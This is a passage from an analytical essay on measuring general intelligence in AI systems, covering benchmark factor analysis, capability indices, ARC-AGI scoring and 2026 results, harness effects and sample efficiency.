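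Krakauer also subtracts the first component from the models' scores and finds that most of the remaining correlations are negative. He argues from this that, beneath the common factor, models gain in one ability by losing in another, but the subtraction would produce negative correlations whatever the models were like. The five benchmarks have almost equal weights in the first component, so what is left of a model's scores must add up to roughly zero, and a model that is above zero on one test has to be below zero on another. With five tests, this forces the average correlation to about −0.25, and Krakauer found −0.24. Competition mathematics still correlated positively with graduate-level science questions (0.59), and grade-school arithmetic with programming (0.53). These exceptions are more interesting because they suggest that there may be narrower abilities below the general one.

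### One scale for many benchmarks

The Epoch Capabilities Index, from Epoch AI, assumes a common factor and turns it into a scale. Each model gets one number for its capability. Each benchmark gets a number for its difficulty and another for its slope, which is how sharply scores rise as models become more capable. The expected score follows an S-shaped curve:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

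A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. A computer searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that together best reproduce the models' actual scores.

This makes it possible to compare models that never took the same test. Suppose an old model scored 90% on an old benchmark and 10% on a new one, and a recent model scored 90% on the new one. The recent model ranks well ahead on the index, even if it never took the old benchmark. When a test saturates, the index can continue with harder ones, because models that took both link the old scores to the new.

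A rise in the index shows that newer models score better on a broad collection of benchmarks, after adjusting for each benchmark's difficulty. This is better evidence of progress than one saturated test, because a company would have to prepare a model for many tests at once to fake the improvement. But the rise can't show that there is one general ability, because the method assigns every model a single number even if one number describes it poorly. A large gain in mathematics and programming could raise the index as much as a smaller gain in everything. The index also leaves out any ability that the benchmarks don't test.

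Krakauer built a similar scale from his first component. The weakest of the 19 models, Llama 2 70B Chat, scores 0, GPT-4 scores 58, and o1-preview scores 100. Scores rise with release date, which he calls "unsurprising and largely uninformative", since companies design each model to improve on the last.

### What the common factor might be

Even in people, psychologists disagree about what produces *g*. Some think it is a real property of the brain, such as how fast or efficiently it processes information. Others follow Godfrey Thomson, who argued in 1916 that *g* could arise just because tests draw on overlapping skills. If the mind had 100 small, unrelated skills and each test drew on a random 50 of them, any two tests would share about 25 skills, so their correlation would be about 25/50, or 0.5. That is close to what psychologists find in people, even though the example includes no general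 ability.

For language models, a more obvious candidate is the scale of training. A company that spends more on training can afford a larger model and more text, and because the text covers nearly every subject, the model improves at history and programming together. Model size correlated with all three of the factors that Burnell and colleagues found, at 0.70 for comprehension, 0.51 for reasoning and 0.49 for language modelling. Ilić and Gignac found a correlation of 0.54 between size and their general factor, with most of the improvement coming below about 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model).

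*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) removes the effect of model size. Across 19 language tasks, the average correlation was 0.64, and it fell to 0.48 after subtracting the score that each model's size would predict. Size therefore accounts for part of the pattern but leaves much of it unexplained. The rest could come from a general ability or from the amount and quality of the training data, which the number of parameters doesn't measure.

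In the same thesis, the number of factors depended on how the scores were scaled. Analysing the raw percentages produced one dominant factor, which accounted for 72% of the variance the tasks shared. With the models and tasks unchanged, converting the percentages to a scale that allows for compression near 0% and 100% produced two factors of similar size, accounting for 41% and 37%. A claim that models have one general ability should at least hold under this kind of rescaling.

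For many purposes, it doesn't matter why models that are good at one test are good at the others. Someone choosing a model to answer legal questions can reasonably take a high score in medicine as a good sign. The cause matters when we want to predict how a model will do on something unlike its training data. If the common factor is an ability to learn and reason, a model's advantage should carry over to unfamiliar tasks, but if it comes from wide reading, the advantage should shrink on tasks that the training data barely covers. The studies above can't distinguish these possibilities, because all of their tests are on subjects that web text covers heavily.

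Experiments that change one thing about a model are more informative than correlations between models that differ in hundreds of ways. In the small experiment by Spiesberger and colleagues, for example, practice on one kind of puzzle did not measurably help with another. The correlations also hint that gains can be limited to particular abilities. In the data of Burnell and colleagues, models that had received extra training to follow instructions tended to be better at reasoning (0.44) but worse at language modelling (−0.50). If the training caused both differences, it can't have acted only through a single ability that reasoning and language modelling both depend on.

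A common factor is also limited as evidence about AGI, because correlations show whether the same models come out ahead on different tests, not how good any of them are. Researchers have found a general factor in dogs and deer, though neither animal has human-level intelligence. And if every model scores zero on a test, the scores don't vary, so the test has no correlation with anything and drops out of the analysis. Factor analysis therefore can't detect an ability that all current models lack, even though someone measuring the distance to AGI would want to know about it.

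### A profile of ten abilities

Hendrycks and colleagues start from human abilities and check a system against each one. They divide each of their ten Cattell-Horn-Carroll abilities into narrower ones, each worth a fixed number of points. On-the-spot reasoning, for example, has four points for induction (finding a rule from examples), two for deduction, two for understanding what other people know, and one each for planning and for adapting to feedback. The framework describes the tasks and gives examples but has no fixed set of questions, so anyone can grade a system with the best tests available at the time. This makes it harder for a system to reach top scores by training on the questions, but two graders may give the same system different scores.

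The published scores, each out of 10, are:

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
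| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

A third of the 30-point gain comes from vision and hearing, where GPT-4 scored zero because it could not process images or sound. Most of the rest comes from reasoning, mathematics, and reading and writing. Three abilities did not improve. Two models are too few for a factor analysis, but if a single underlying ability had driven the gain, we would expect every score to have risen.

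The totals for each ability also hide some failures. GPT-5 got 4 out of 10 for visual processing but zero for its visual reasoning component, which includes tasks such as identifying which shape is a rotated copy of another. It also scored zero for adapting to feedback, which requires working out an unstated sorting rule when told only whether each guess is right. Its 4 for memory retrieval came entirely from producing ideas and words fluently, since it scored zero for avoiding made-up facts.

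The table shows where AI was weak in 2025. Some of those gaps may have closed since, but the project page still had no later scores in August 2026.

### How much a missing ability should count

Adding up the ten scores lets strength in one ability make up for weakness in another. A system that scores 90% on nine abilities and zero on the tenth has an arithmetic mean of (9 × 90 + 0) / 10 = 81%, which sounds close to AGI. The geometric mean multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, so a single zero makes the result zero. Using it assumes that the other abilities cannot make up for one that is missing entirely.

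Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a total can hide such a gap, and they recommend reporting the whole profile alongside the total. They also describe how one ability can disguise the lack of another. A model that can read very long texts may seem to remember a project because someone has pasted in all the previous notes, but this becomes expensive and eventually fails when the work lasts for weeks.

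Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes an average between the two extremes. He uses a family of means with an adjustable exponent, *p*:

mean = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s₁₀^p) / 10)^(1/p)

When *p* is 1, this is the arithmetic mean. As *p* approaches 0, it becomes the geometric mean, and at −1 it is the harmonic mean, which low scores pull down even further. Fourati calculates the result for every value of *p* from −1 to 1 and averages them. On this measure, GPT-4 scores 7% and GPT-5 scores 24%, compared with arithmetic means of 27% and 58% in his paper. The GPT-5 mean is one point higher than the figure Hendrycks and colleagues now give. Fourati also applied the method to newer models, including Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, but he used 17 ordinary benchmarks instead of the ten abilities, so those results can't be added to the table above.

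The new measure rightly penalises a missing ability, but it is extremely sensitive to zeros. The invented system with nine scores of 90% and one zero would get about 33%. If the missing ability improved to just 10%, the arithmetic mean would rise from 81% to 82%, while Fourati's measure would jump to about 70%. Such a small improvement hardly seems enough to take a system from a third of the way to AGI to more than two thirds. The formula also breaks down for scores of zero when *p* is zero or negative, so Fourati replaces each zero with a tiny positive number. GPT-5's true geometric mean is zero, and the 16% he reports depends on the number he chose.

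He argues that 24% is more realistic than 58% because GPT-5 scored between about 10% and 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract puzzles. But percentages on different tests aren't on a common scale, and an easier set of puzzles would have made 58% look more realistic.

A harder problem is deciding which abilities are essential. A deaf person would score close to zero on auditory processing, so the geometric mean would put their general intelligence at about zero, which is absurd. The arithmetic mean would deduct up to ten points, which is sensible in this case, but it deducts the same ten points from a system that can't learn anything lasting. No formula that treats all ten abilities alike can get both cases right. Someone has to argue, for each ability, whether a general intelligence can do without it. Until then, the profile of scores is more informative than any total.

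### When a machine takes a test designed for people

A profile also needs a standard to compare the machine with. Hendrycks and colleagues use a well-educated adult, and largely leave it to the grader to judge what such a person could do. Google DeepMind's framework of March 2026 also has ten abilities, but it uses a three-stage protocol that includes testing a representative group of people. The company's earlier "Levels of AGI" did not specify how to measure human skill. With the group's results, an evaluator can report, for example, that a system did better than 95% of people on one ability and 5% on another. This standard is lower in one respect, because the typical member of such a group is less educated than the adult Hendrycks and colleagues have in mind.

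Even with better human baselines, a test may measure one thing in people and another in machines. Repeating back a list of digits tests a person's short-term memory, because people can hold only a few items in mind. A language model still has the whole list in its input, so a perfect score is weak evidence of how much information it can work with at once. A wide vocabulary is a sign of learning ability in people partly because people in similar circumstances hear and read roughly similar amounts. A model trained on much of the web would have a wide vocabulary even if it were a slow learner.

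Some evidence supports this worry. Ilić and Gignac chose their 12 tests to represent four abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory and expected the models' scores to fall into the same four groups, but they didn't. The four-ability statistical model gave impossible results (negative variances), and the only group left alongside the general factor was a mixture of knowledge and reading. Experts also sometimes disagree about what a test measures. Ilić and Gignac class HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a short description, as a test of reasoning. Burnell and colleagues labelled it a test of knowledge, and in their analysis it grouped with comprehension.

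One could reply that the ten abilities are a checklist of what people can do, which doesn't have to describe how machines work inside. This is a good defence of the low scores. If GPT-5 cannot say the next day what a story was about, it lacks an ability that a well-educated adult has, however its memory is built. The reply is a weaker defence of the high scores. Logic tests have been validated on people, so we can expect a person who solves one set of unfamiliar problems to usually solve others. Researchers have to check separately whether this holds for a machine, by giving it problems that differ from anything it has practised.

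## What would show that a system can master an unfamiliar domain without retraining?

A test of how well a system handles new problems has to specify how unfamiliar those problems are. François Chollet's 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence* sets out a scale for this. A program that plays noughts and crosses from a stored table of every position does not generalise at all. An image classifier trained on thousands of photos of cats and dogs shows local generalisation when it correctly labels a new photo, because it is still doing the task it was trained on. Broad generalisation covers a whole family of related tasks, including situations nobody planned for. Chollet's example is a robot that could walk into any kitchen and make a cup of coffee. Extreme generalisation is the ability to handle tasks that share only abstract features with anything the system has met before. In 2019, Chollet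 thought only living things had this ability.

Chollet also wanted the task to be new to the system's developers. A chess program faces positions that are new to it in almost every game, but its programmers knew the rules of chess and could build in whatever those rules require, so part of the intelligence it displays is theirs. The same is true when a company trains a language model on thousands of practice problems of a type it expects on a test. *ARC-AGI*, ARC Prize's introduction to its tests, includes this requirement in its definition of AGI, under which a system must adapt to problems that its creators "did not anticipate".

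A system meets the milestone of cross-domain transfer when it applies what it learned in some domains to perform in a different one, using only its existing weights and what it observes during the task. Success doesn't count if a developer collects examples from the new domain and adjusts the weights until the system does well, because the developer has then done part of the work.

### ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2

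Each task in ARC-AGI-1, which Chollet released with his paper, shows a few pairs of coloured grids. A hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and the test-taker must infer the rule and apply it to a new grid. The rule is different every time, so memorised answers don't help. People need about 30 seconds per ARC-AGI-1 task, according to ARC Prize's technical paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

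Machines did poorly on these tasks for years. The winner of a 2020 competition solved about 20% of the private tasks by trying huge numbers of programs assembled from hand-written operations. Language models did worse, with GPT-3 scoring 0% and GPT-4o scoring 5% four years later. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3, which reasons at length before answering, scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing. Chollet called this an important jump (quoted in Willison, 2024) and also noted that o3 had trained on the public ARC tasks.

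ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025 with the same format but longer chains of reasoning, and its tasks take people about five minutes. At launch, ARC Prize (2025) reported that at least two people had solved each task within two attempts, while language models without extended reasoning scored 0% and reasoning systems scored in single digits. By July 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* page listed GPT-5.6 at 92.5%.

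ARC Prize itself doubts that these gains show only better reasoning. A company can have a model invent similar tasks and solve them, then train it on the reasoning behind the solutions that an automatic checker confirms. After millions of these tasks, the model may have practised something close to every rule in the private tests. The foundation believes this has happened, whether or not anyone intended it. Its evidence is a reasoning trace in which Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used the ARC numbering of colours (3 for green, 6 for magenta), although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the numbering.

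In September 2026, a model with 75 million parameters, trained only on ARC data, reportedly solved about 76% of ARC-AGI-1's public evaluation tasks. That is close to o3's score, although o3 was tested on a different set of tasks. A model this small, trained on nothing else, can't hold a conversation, let alone match the breadth of human ability. Narrow systems can therefore do well on ARC-AGI-1, so a high score on it is now weak evidence of general ability. Each of Chollet's tasks was new to the system, but after a few years developers were thoroughly familiar with the format.

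The competition entries also make it harder to say what counts as retraining. A 2024 entry that scored 53.5% on the private ARC-AGI-1 tasks relied on test-time training, in which the program adjusts its weights on the examples in each task before it answers. The program does this without a developer's help, so the process is arguably closer to learning than to retraining. But the entry's developers had chosen that training procedure specifically for ARC tasks.

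### What a player of ARC-AGI-3 has to discover

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the paired grids with 135 games. At each turn, the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and chooses one action. Each game allows some combination of five keys, an undo button and clicking on a cell. Nobody tells the player what the keys do, which objects matter or how to win. Players have to find this out by acting and watching what changes, then plan a route to the goal they have inferred.

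The designers tried to keep outside knowledge from helping. The games contain no letters, numbers or recognisable pictures, and no conventions such as green for "go". They require only a basic understanding of objects, shapes, physics and agents that pursue goals. Each public game has six to ten levels, starting with a simple tutorial. Later levels combine everything that came before or add new mechanics. For example, *Memento 3* (2026) describes how the last level of the game ls20 hides everything outside the player's immediate surroundings.

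ARC Prize tested its games for novelty by asking whether one program could solve two of them and still be less than half as long as two separate solutions combined. If it could, the games were probably too similar. The foundation also ran random players through every game for up to a million moves to confirm that they would not beat the levels after the tutorial by luck.

Of the 135 games, 25 are public, 55 form the Semi-Private set for testing commercial models, and 55 are fully private and reserved for a competition. The private games are harder and use mechanics that mostly don't appear in the public ones. This difference is meant to address what went wrong with the earlier tests, because generating thousands of variations on the public games should help less if the private games work differently.

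The human testers came to a centre in San Francisco for 90-minute sessions. They received the same instructions as the models and had one attempt at each game, with a soft limit of 20 minutes. They earned $115 to $140 per session plus $5 for each game solved. About ten people tried each game, and ARC Prize kept a game only if at least two of them finished it.

The average tester fell well short of finishing every game. In ARC Prize's figures for the 25 public games, testers finished the game in 145 of 342 attempts (42%). All ten testers finished one game, but only 2 of 14 finished another. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) estimates from the gameplay logs that the average tester would score 48% on the public games. OpenAI stands to gain from a low human score, but the completion rate makes this estimate plausible. Some testers may have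 lost interest, since the median unsuccessful attempt lasted about six minutes and success earned only $5.

### How the scoring works

The score measures how many actions a system needs to finish each level compared with the human baseline. ARC Prize divides the baseline by the system's actions and squares the result:

level score = (human actions / system actions)²

If the baseline is 10 actions, a system that takes 14 scores (10/14)² = 51%, one that takes 20 scores 25%, and one that takes 100 would score 1%. Squaring the ratio heavily penalises a system that finds the answer by trying everything. The 100-action case can't occur in an official run, because ARC Prize stops a system after five times the human number of actions. Any system that finishes a level within that limit therefore scores at least (1/5)² = 4% on it.

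Under this rule, only actions that affect the game count, so a system can reason for any length of time between moves, or build a simulation of the game and practise in it.

Later levels carry more weight. In a game with five levels, the weights rise from 1 for the first level to 5 for the last, for a total of 15. Suppose a system scores 115%, 100%, 51% and 25% on the first four levels and never finishes the fifth. Its score for the game is (1 × 1.15 + 2 × 1 + 3 × 0.51 + 4 × 0.25) / 15 = 38%. The game score can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed, here 10/15 or 67%, so a system can't make up for failing the hard levels by finishing the easy ones quickly.

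ARC Prize revised the scoring rules in April 2026. Originally, the baseline for each level was the second-best of the ten human players, and no level could score above 100%, as The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported. One lucky player could set a baseline that even good play would not reach. The baseline is now the median player among those who finished the level, and a level can score up to 115%. The equation in the revised paper applies the limit before squaring, which would allow 132%, but the paper's text gives 115% as the maximum. *Memento 3* applies the limit after squaring, which agrees with the text.

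Because the 115% allowance lets a fast level compensate for a slow one, a score of 100% guarantees only that a system finished every level and matched the baseline on average within each game. ARC Prize says that a system scoring 100% has matched or beaten the median human efficiency on every level, but a system can reach that score while falling short on some levels.

### From under 1% to saturation in eight months

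No model reached 1% when ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 leads the revised paper's table with 0.50%. The next models, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, scored 0.43% and 0.18%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* reported Chollet's view that spring that a rapid rise in scores would be real progress toward AGI, and the rise began in July.

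| Date (2026) | Model | Semi-Private score | Harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | Official launch harness |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% | Standard |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% | Official harness |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | Standard |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra | 99.9% | Provider Adapter |
| 13 October | Gemini 4 Argon | 97.46% | Not stated |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.72% | Not stated |
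| 10 November | Gemini 4 Carbon | 99.09% | Not stated |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 | 100.00% | Not stated |

The October and November results come from ARC Prize's results list, which doesn't include the harness used. The list shows Astra at 99.95%, its Provider Adapter score before rounding, so the later scores probably come from adapters too. If so, they are comparable with Astra's 99.9% but don't show how those models would do with the Standard harness.

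The same score can come from very different performances. A system that finished every level but needed 26% more actions than the baseline would get 63%, and so could one that played very well but failed the last levels of many games. Unfinished games were clearly the main problem for Opus 5. At the time, models had solved only six of the 25 public games between them, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*.

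Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness, and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 7.8% with the same harness, so these are the fair figures for measuring the model's improvement. Many reports instead compare Sol's 7.8% with Astra's 99.9%, a gap that reflects both a better model and a different harness. Constantin (2026) admits in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that her own publication had made this comparison.

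Scores on the older ARC tests poorly predicted scores on ARC-AGI-3. In July, GPT-5.6 scored 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2 and 7.78% on ARC-AGI-3. In November, a smaller model, Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small, scored 81.7% and 2.55%. These models could infer a rule from examples they were given, but mostly failed when they had to find the evidence themselves. In at least GPT-5.6's case, the software around the model partly caused the low ARC-AGI-3 score.

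### Does a harness supply intelligence or only memory?

A high score can come from the harness rather than the model. ARC Prize released a harness that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human players' moves. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* records that another, which the foundation built with what it calls "maximum human intelligence", scored 95.3% on those games in April. Neither score is evidence about a model's ability. Under the launch rules, every model therefore got the same short prompt and no tools, and the foundation argued that a future AGI should not need task-specific help from people.

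In ARC Prize's best-known example, a harness from Duke University let a model write Python code to search its own record of the game. The harness raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of the game tr87, but on the game bp35 the model scored 0% with or without it. The foundation concluded that a hand-made harness works only on games its designers have seen.

The example is weaker support for this than it appears. The designers worked from three games (ls20, ft09 and vc33), which include neither tr87 nor bp35, and ARC Prize says they could not see the rest of the public set at the time. People also found bp35 harder, with only 2 of 14 finishing it compared with 6 of 12 for tr87. The harness may therefore have transferred to some unseen games and failed on one that is also hard for people.

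The Provider Adapter behind Astra's 99.9% is a different kind of software. In July, OpenAI had investigated why GPT-5.6 Sol scored so poorly on simple puzzles when it had beaten commercial video games. OpenAI found that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model had access to its past moves and brief notes, but not the plans that had led to them, so it had to work out the game again at every turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages when the record exceeded 175,000 characters.

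OpenAI then turned on retained reasoning and compaction, which condenses old material instead of deleting it. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text.

Chollet accepted much of this criticism. He said that general settings any customer can use are fair, but harnesses made for the benchmark, or containing knowledge of its format, remain off limits. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he conceded that different settings for different companies create "a potential parity issue". This issue may already have existed, because Anthropic's interface reportedly offered features missing from the one ARC Prize used for OpenAI's models. By September, ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* included results from both harnesses.

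The case for treating the adapter as mere memory is strong, because the adapter contains no information about the games and the human testers could remember their thoughts between key presses. A person who forgot them after each press would also do badly on a game that requires dozens of connected moves.

Memory alone does not explain Astra's result. With retained reasoning and compaction, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3% on the easier public games, while Astra scored 99.9% on the harder Semi-Private games. OpenAI ran the first test and ARC Prize the second, so the software may not have been identical, but most of the 60-point difference must come from the model. Memory and tools did little for earlier models. OpenClaw, a general-purpose agent program that ARC Prize adapted for the games, had memory and could run code, but scored only 5.2% on the public set in May.

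A sceptic can reply that the Standard harness also allows memory, because the model may carry forward any notes it chooses. A very intelligent player with amnesia could write notes good enough to continue from. Yet at maximum reasoning effort, Astra scored about 36 points lower with the Standard harness than with the adapter, which suggests that it doesn't reliably put what it has learned into notes it can use later. That is a real weakness, but it concerns how well the model can work around missing memory, not whether it can learn an unfamiliar game.

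Constantin points out that Astra still scored 96.7% in the adapter with reasoning effort set to "none". That is 34 points above its best score in the Standard harness, and it complicates both arguments. A model that does no private reasoning should have little to retain, so retained reasoning can't be the whole explanation. Compaction may matter more because it preserves a usable record of the game.

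The harness also matters for the most quoted claim about Astra and people, ARC Prize's report that Astra used fewer actions than the median tested human on 96% of levels. According to *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter* (Buntz, 2026), this figure comes from a run that used the Provider Adapter at maximum reasoning effort and scored 98.6%. In that run, Astra used 51.7% fewer moves per level on average. The claim therefore doesn't describe the run that scored 62.7% or the one that scored 99.9% at a lower reasoning setting.

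With the adapter, Astra learned these games more efficiently than most of the people who finished them. Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize said in a statement on OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, that Astra had effectively reached human parity on the benchmark. Its Standard score of 62.7% is probably also higher than the average tester's, which OpenAI put at 48% on easier games.

### What saturation leaves unsettled

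Astra had presumably not encountered the individual Semi-Private games before, but its developers already knew about this type of game. ARC Prize had published three examples in July 2025 and 25 by March 2026, along with a full description of the format. Any company could have built thousands of similar games and trained a model to explore, infer rules and plan in them. The official leaderboard is supposed to discount systems trained this way, but ARC Prize can't inspect the training data of commercial models.

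No public evidence shows that OpenAI did this with Astra, and practice on invented games would not reveal the rules of the hidden ones. If such practice was enough to beat people at 55 games with different mechanics, the result would still be impressive. On Chollet's scale, it would be broad generalisation, since the model handled new members of a known family. Astra's score cannot show extreme generalisation, because showing that would require a kind of task that neither the model nor its developers had prepared for.

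ARC Prize does not treat saturation as proof of AGI because the games are bounded and deterministic, Buntz reports. Its co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet", according to The Next Web. In a deterministic game, the same action in the same situation always has the same effect, so one careful experiment can settle a question about the rules. In domains like medicine or negotiation, the same action can have different results each time, so a learner has to distinguish rules from coincidences.

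In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of claims about language models, questioned how robust the model's abilities are. A robust ability should survive changes in the details of a task. ARC-AGI-3 partly tests this, because mechanics change from level to level and the private games differ from the public ones. But every game has the same grid, small set of controls and progression through levels, so the benchmark can't show whether Astra would do as well if those changed too.

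The next test in the series could be more informative at launch than ARC-AGI-3 is now, because developers would not have had time to practise on it. ARC Prize plans a new version every year through the fifth, according to TBPN Digest's *ARC Prize launches ARC-AGI v3* (2026). A high score at the launch of a fourth version would be strong evidence of transfer, but a low score would be harder to interpret, because the foundation designs each version to be "easy for humans, hard for AI" (*ARC Prize 2025*, 2026) and so looks for tasks that current models do badly. This is a good way to find remaining gaps, but a model could improve at most unfamiliar tasks and still start near zero on a test built around its weaknesses.

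### Other tests of transfer

Giving the same models other unfamiliar games is one way to test whether success on ARC-AGI-3 reflects a general ability. Guanghan Ning's Witness is a private collection of interactive puzzle games, so developers have had less opportunity to train for it. The Decoder reported in July that Claude Opus 5 scored 43.4 on Witness, statistically tied with the Chinese model Kimi K3 and Anthropic's Fable 5. Opus 5 improved on its predecessor, Opus 4.8, by much less than it did on ARC-AGI-3.

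The results on individual Witness games are more informative than the total score. On a puzzle with common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making a move. It must have recognised the type of puzzle, since it had not yet been able to observe how this one worked. On another game, which combined rules in a less familiar way, Opus 5 did worse than Opus 4.8. Ning thinks this fits a model trained on puzzles of the same genre, though his test can't identify what Anthropic used. A single private benchmark with a few informative games is weak evidence, and the reported scores predate Astra. Still, we would expect this kind of result if part of the gain on ARC-AGI-3 came from practice with the format.

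Another way to test transfer is to keep a game's logic and change how the player perceives it. *DiG-bench* (2026) introduces a set of text games whose rules the player must discover. It also presents text versions of five public ARC-AGI-3 games, with short strings of characters in place of the coloured grids. People needed fewer moves than models in the original games, but not in the text versions. This suggests that some of the models' early trouble with ARC-AGI-3 came from difficulty with seeing and handling space rather than with discovering rules. ARC Prize had argued that perception was not the limiting factor, because the Duke harness enabled Opus 4.6 to play tr87 well from the same frames. But that harness let the model analyse the frames with code, which may have spared it much of the perceptual work. The text versions were not exact copies either, since the logic of some puzzles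 depends on space.

DiG-bench also compares a model's progress when it receives the rules with its progress when it has to find them. This separates two causes of failure that a single score combines. If a model does well only with the rules, it has trouble discovering how the domain works. If it does badly both times, it can't plan well enough to use the rules.

Commercial games provide looser evidence. OpenAI's July post cites a demonstration by Ethan Mollick in which GPT-5.6 Sol beat a randomised daily challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a card game released after the model's training data ended. The model can't have read guides to this game, but it had very probably read a great deal about the first Slay the Spire. The win is therefore a good example of applying existing knowledge to a closely related game, but weaker evidence about unfamiliar domains.

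Familiar tasks with altered requirements test for the opposite risk, that a system will follow an old habit when it no longer applies. MaxxBench alters programming tasks in this way, and the 13-to-16-point drops there show that even strong models lose some of their skill when details change. Those models had written instructions to work from, however. A stricter test would change a rule in a well-known game without telling the system, then count how many moves it needs to notice.

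## How much experience does a system need, compared with a person?

Sample efficiency is how little experience a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. One way to measure it is to count the moves a player needs to learn a game. Chollet separates skill from the ability to acquire it, and considers the more efficient of two learners more intelligent if both started with about the same knowledge.

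### Chollet's formula

*On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) turns this view into a formula. A system's intelligence over some range of tasks is the average, across those tasks, of:

value × skill × Σ [probability × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)]

Skill is the level of performance that counts as having learned the task, and value is how much we care about reaching it. The sum covers every course of training that brings the system to that level, each weighted by its likelihood, so a learner that succeeds only half the time gets about half the credit.

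The other three terms depend on the shortest computer program that could do the task well enough. If that program is 1,000 bits long and the system already contains 200 of those bits before training, its priors are 0.2. Experience is the relevant information that training offers and the system has not yet absorbed. Information that a slow learner fails to absorb counts again the next time it appears. If a fast learner picks up all it needs in ten steps and a slow one takes 100, the formula counts ten steps of experience for the first and 100 for the second.

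Generalisation difficulty is the share of the program needed for the test that someone would still have to write if they already had the starting system and the shortest program that performs perfectly in training. It is zero when the test only repeats the training.

Now take two learners, A and B, that always reach the required skill, and set value × skill to 1. Both have priors of 0.2 and face a generalisation difficulty of 0.5. A needs experience of 0.3, but B has to see the same material many times and accumulates 4.8:

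A: 0.5 / (0.2 + 0.3) = 1.0

B: 0.5 / (0.2 + 4.8) = 0.1

B's developer could respond by building 90% of the solution into B. B would then need less practice, say 0.1, but at most 10% of the solution would remain for it to find, so the difficulty might drop to 0.05. B would now score 0.05 / (0.9 + 0.1) = 0.05, half its earlier score, even though it needs less practice than A.

Nobody appears to have calculated this score for a real system, and nobody could do so exactly, because no general procedure can find the shortest program for an arbitrary task. Chollet concedes that it would be "generally impractical to fully quantify prior knowledge". For a language model, that would mean working out how much of its training text bears on the task. To calculate the score, someone also has to choose the tasks and decide how much each should count.

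As a practical substitute, Chollet recommends comparing systems that can learn the same tasks, start with similar knowledge, and can all reach a fixed level of skill. The most intelligent system is the one that needs the least experience to reach that level. He doesn't claim that this is the only correct definition of intelligence. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary written as a dialogue, doubts that efficient learning covers everything people mean by intelligence, but accepts that it is a manifestation of it. Efficient learning can still serve as a milestone, because a milestone only has to test something that an AGI must be able to do.

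### Frostbite

The classic comparison uses Frostbite, a 1983 Atari game in which the player builds an igloo by jumping between moving ice floes and has to get inside before time runs out. *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (Lake et al., 2016) examined how the deep Q-network (DQN) had learned to play it. DQN, a system from 2015, learned 49 Atari games by reinforcement, trying actions and adjusting its weights toward those that earned more points.

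DQN played Frostbite for 200 million frames, or about 924 hours, while the professional player it was compared with had about two hours of practice. In a controlled test, DQN reached less than 10% of the professional's level. Later versions reached 83% and 96% of that level but still learned slowly. The version that reached 83% was barely better than random play after two hours and had reached 46% after 231 hours.

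Two members of Lake's team then tried the game after watching two minutes of expert play on YouTube. After about five minutes they scored 3,520 and 4,060 points, and within 20 minutes they had scored 7,810 and 6,710. The professional's average was 4,335. This was an informal test, and it's easier to score well in one session than to average a high score over 30 sessions. But it suggests that two hours is a generous estimate of the time a person needs to learn the game.

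A reviewer of the paper objected that the comparison was unfair, because people come to a new game with years of relevant experience and DQN starts from nothing. Lake and colleagues agreed and said this was their point. In their view, people never start from scratch, and a machine that learns like a person would also have to bring earlier knowledge to new tasks.

### Learning Atari games in two hours

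Researchers soon tried to close the gap in playing time. The Atari 100k benchmark gives a system 100,000 actions in each of 26 games, or roughly two hours of play per game. A score of 0% is random play and 100% is the human reference score. EfficientZero, introduced in *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2021), was the first system to beat the human reference on both the mean (194%) and the median (109%). DQN had a median of 96% on the same games after 500 times as much play.

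EfficientZero learns more from each frame by building a model of the game, which it uses to look several moves ahead. After each action, it compares its prediction of the next screen, in compressed form, with the one that appeared. This comparison gives it hundreds of numbers to learn from at each step, while the game score gives it one. When Ye and colleagues removed the comparison, the median score fell from 109% to 34%.

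The results varied enormously between games:
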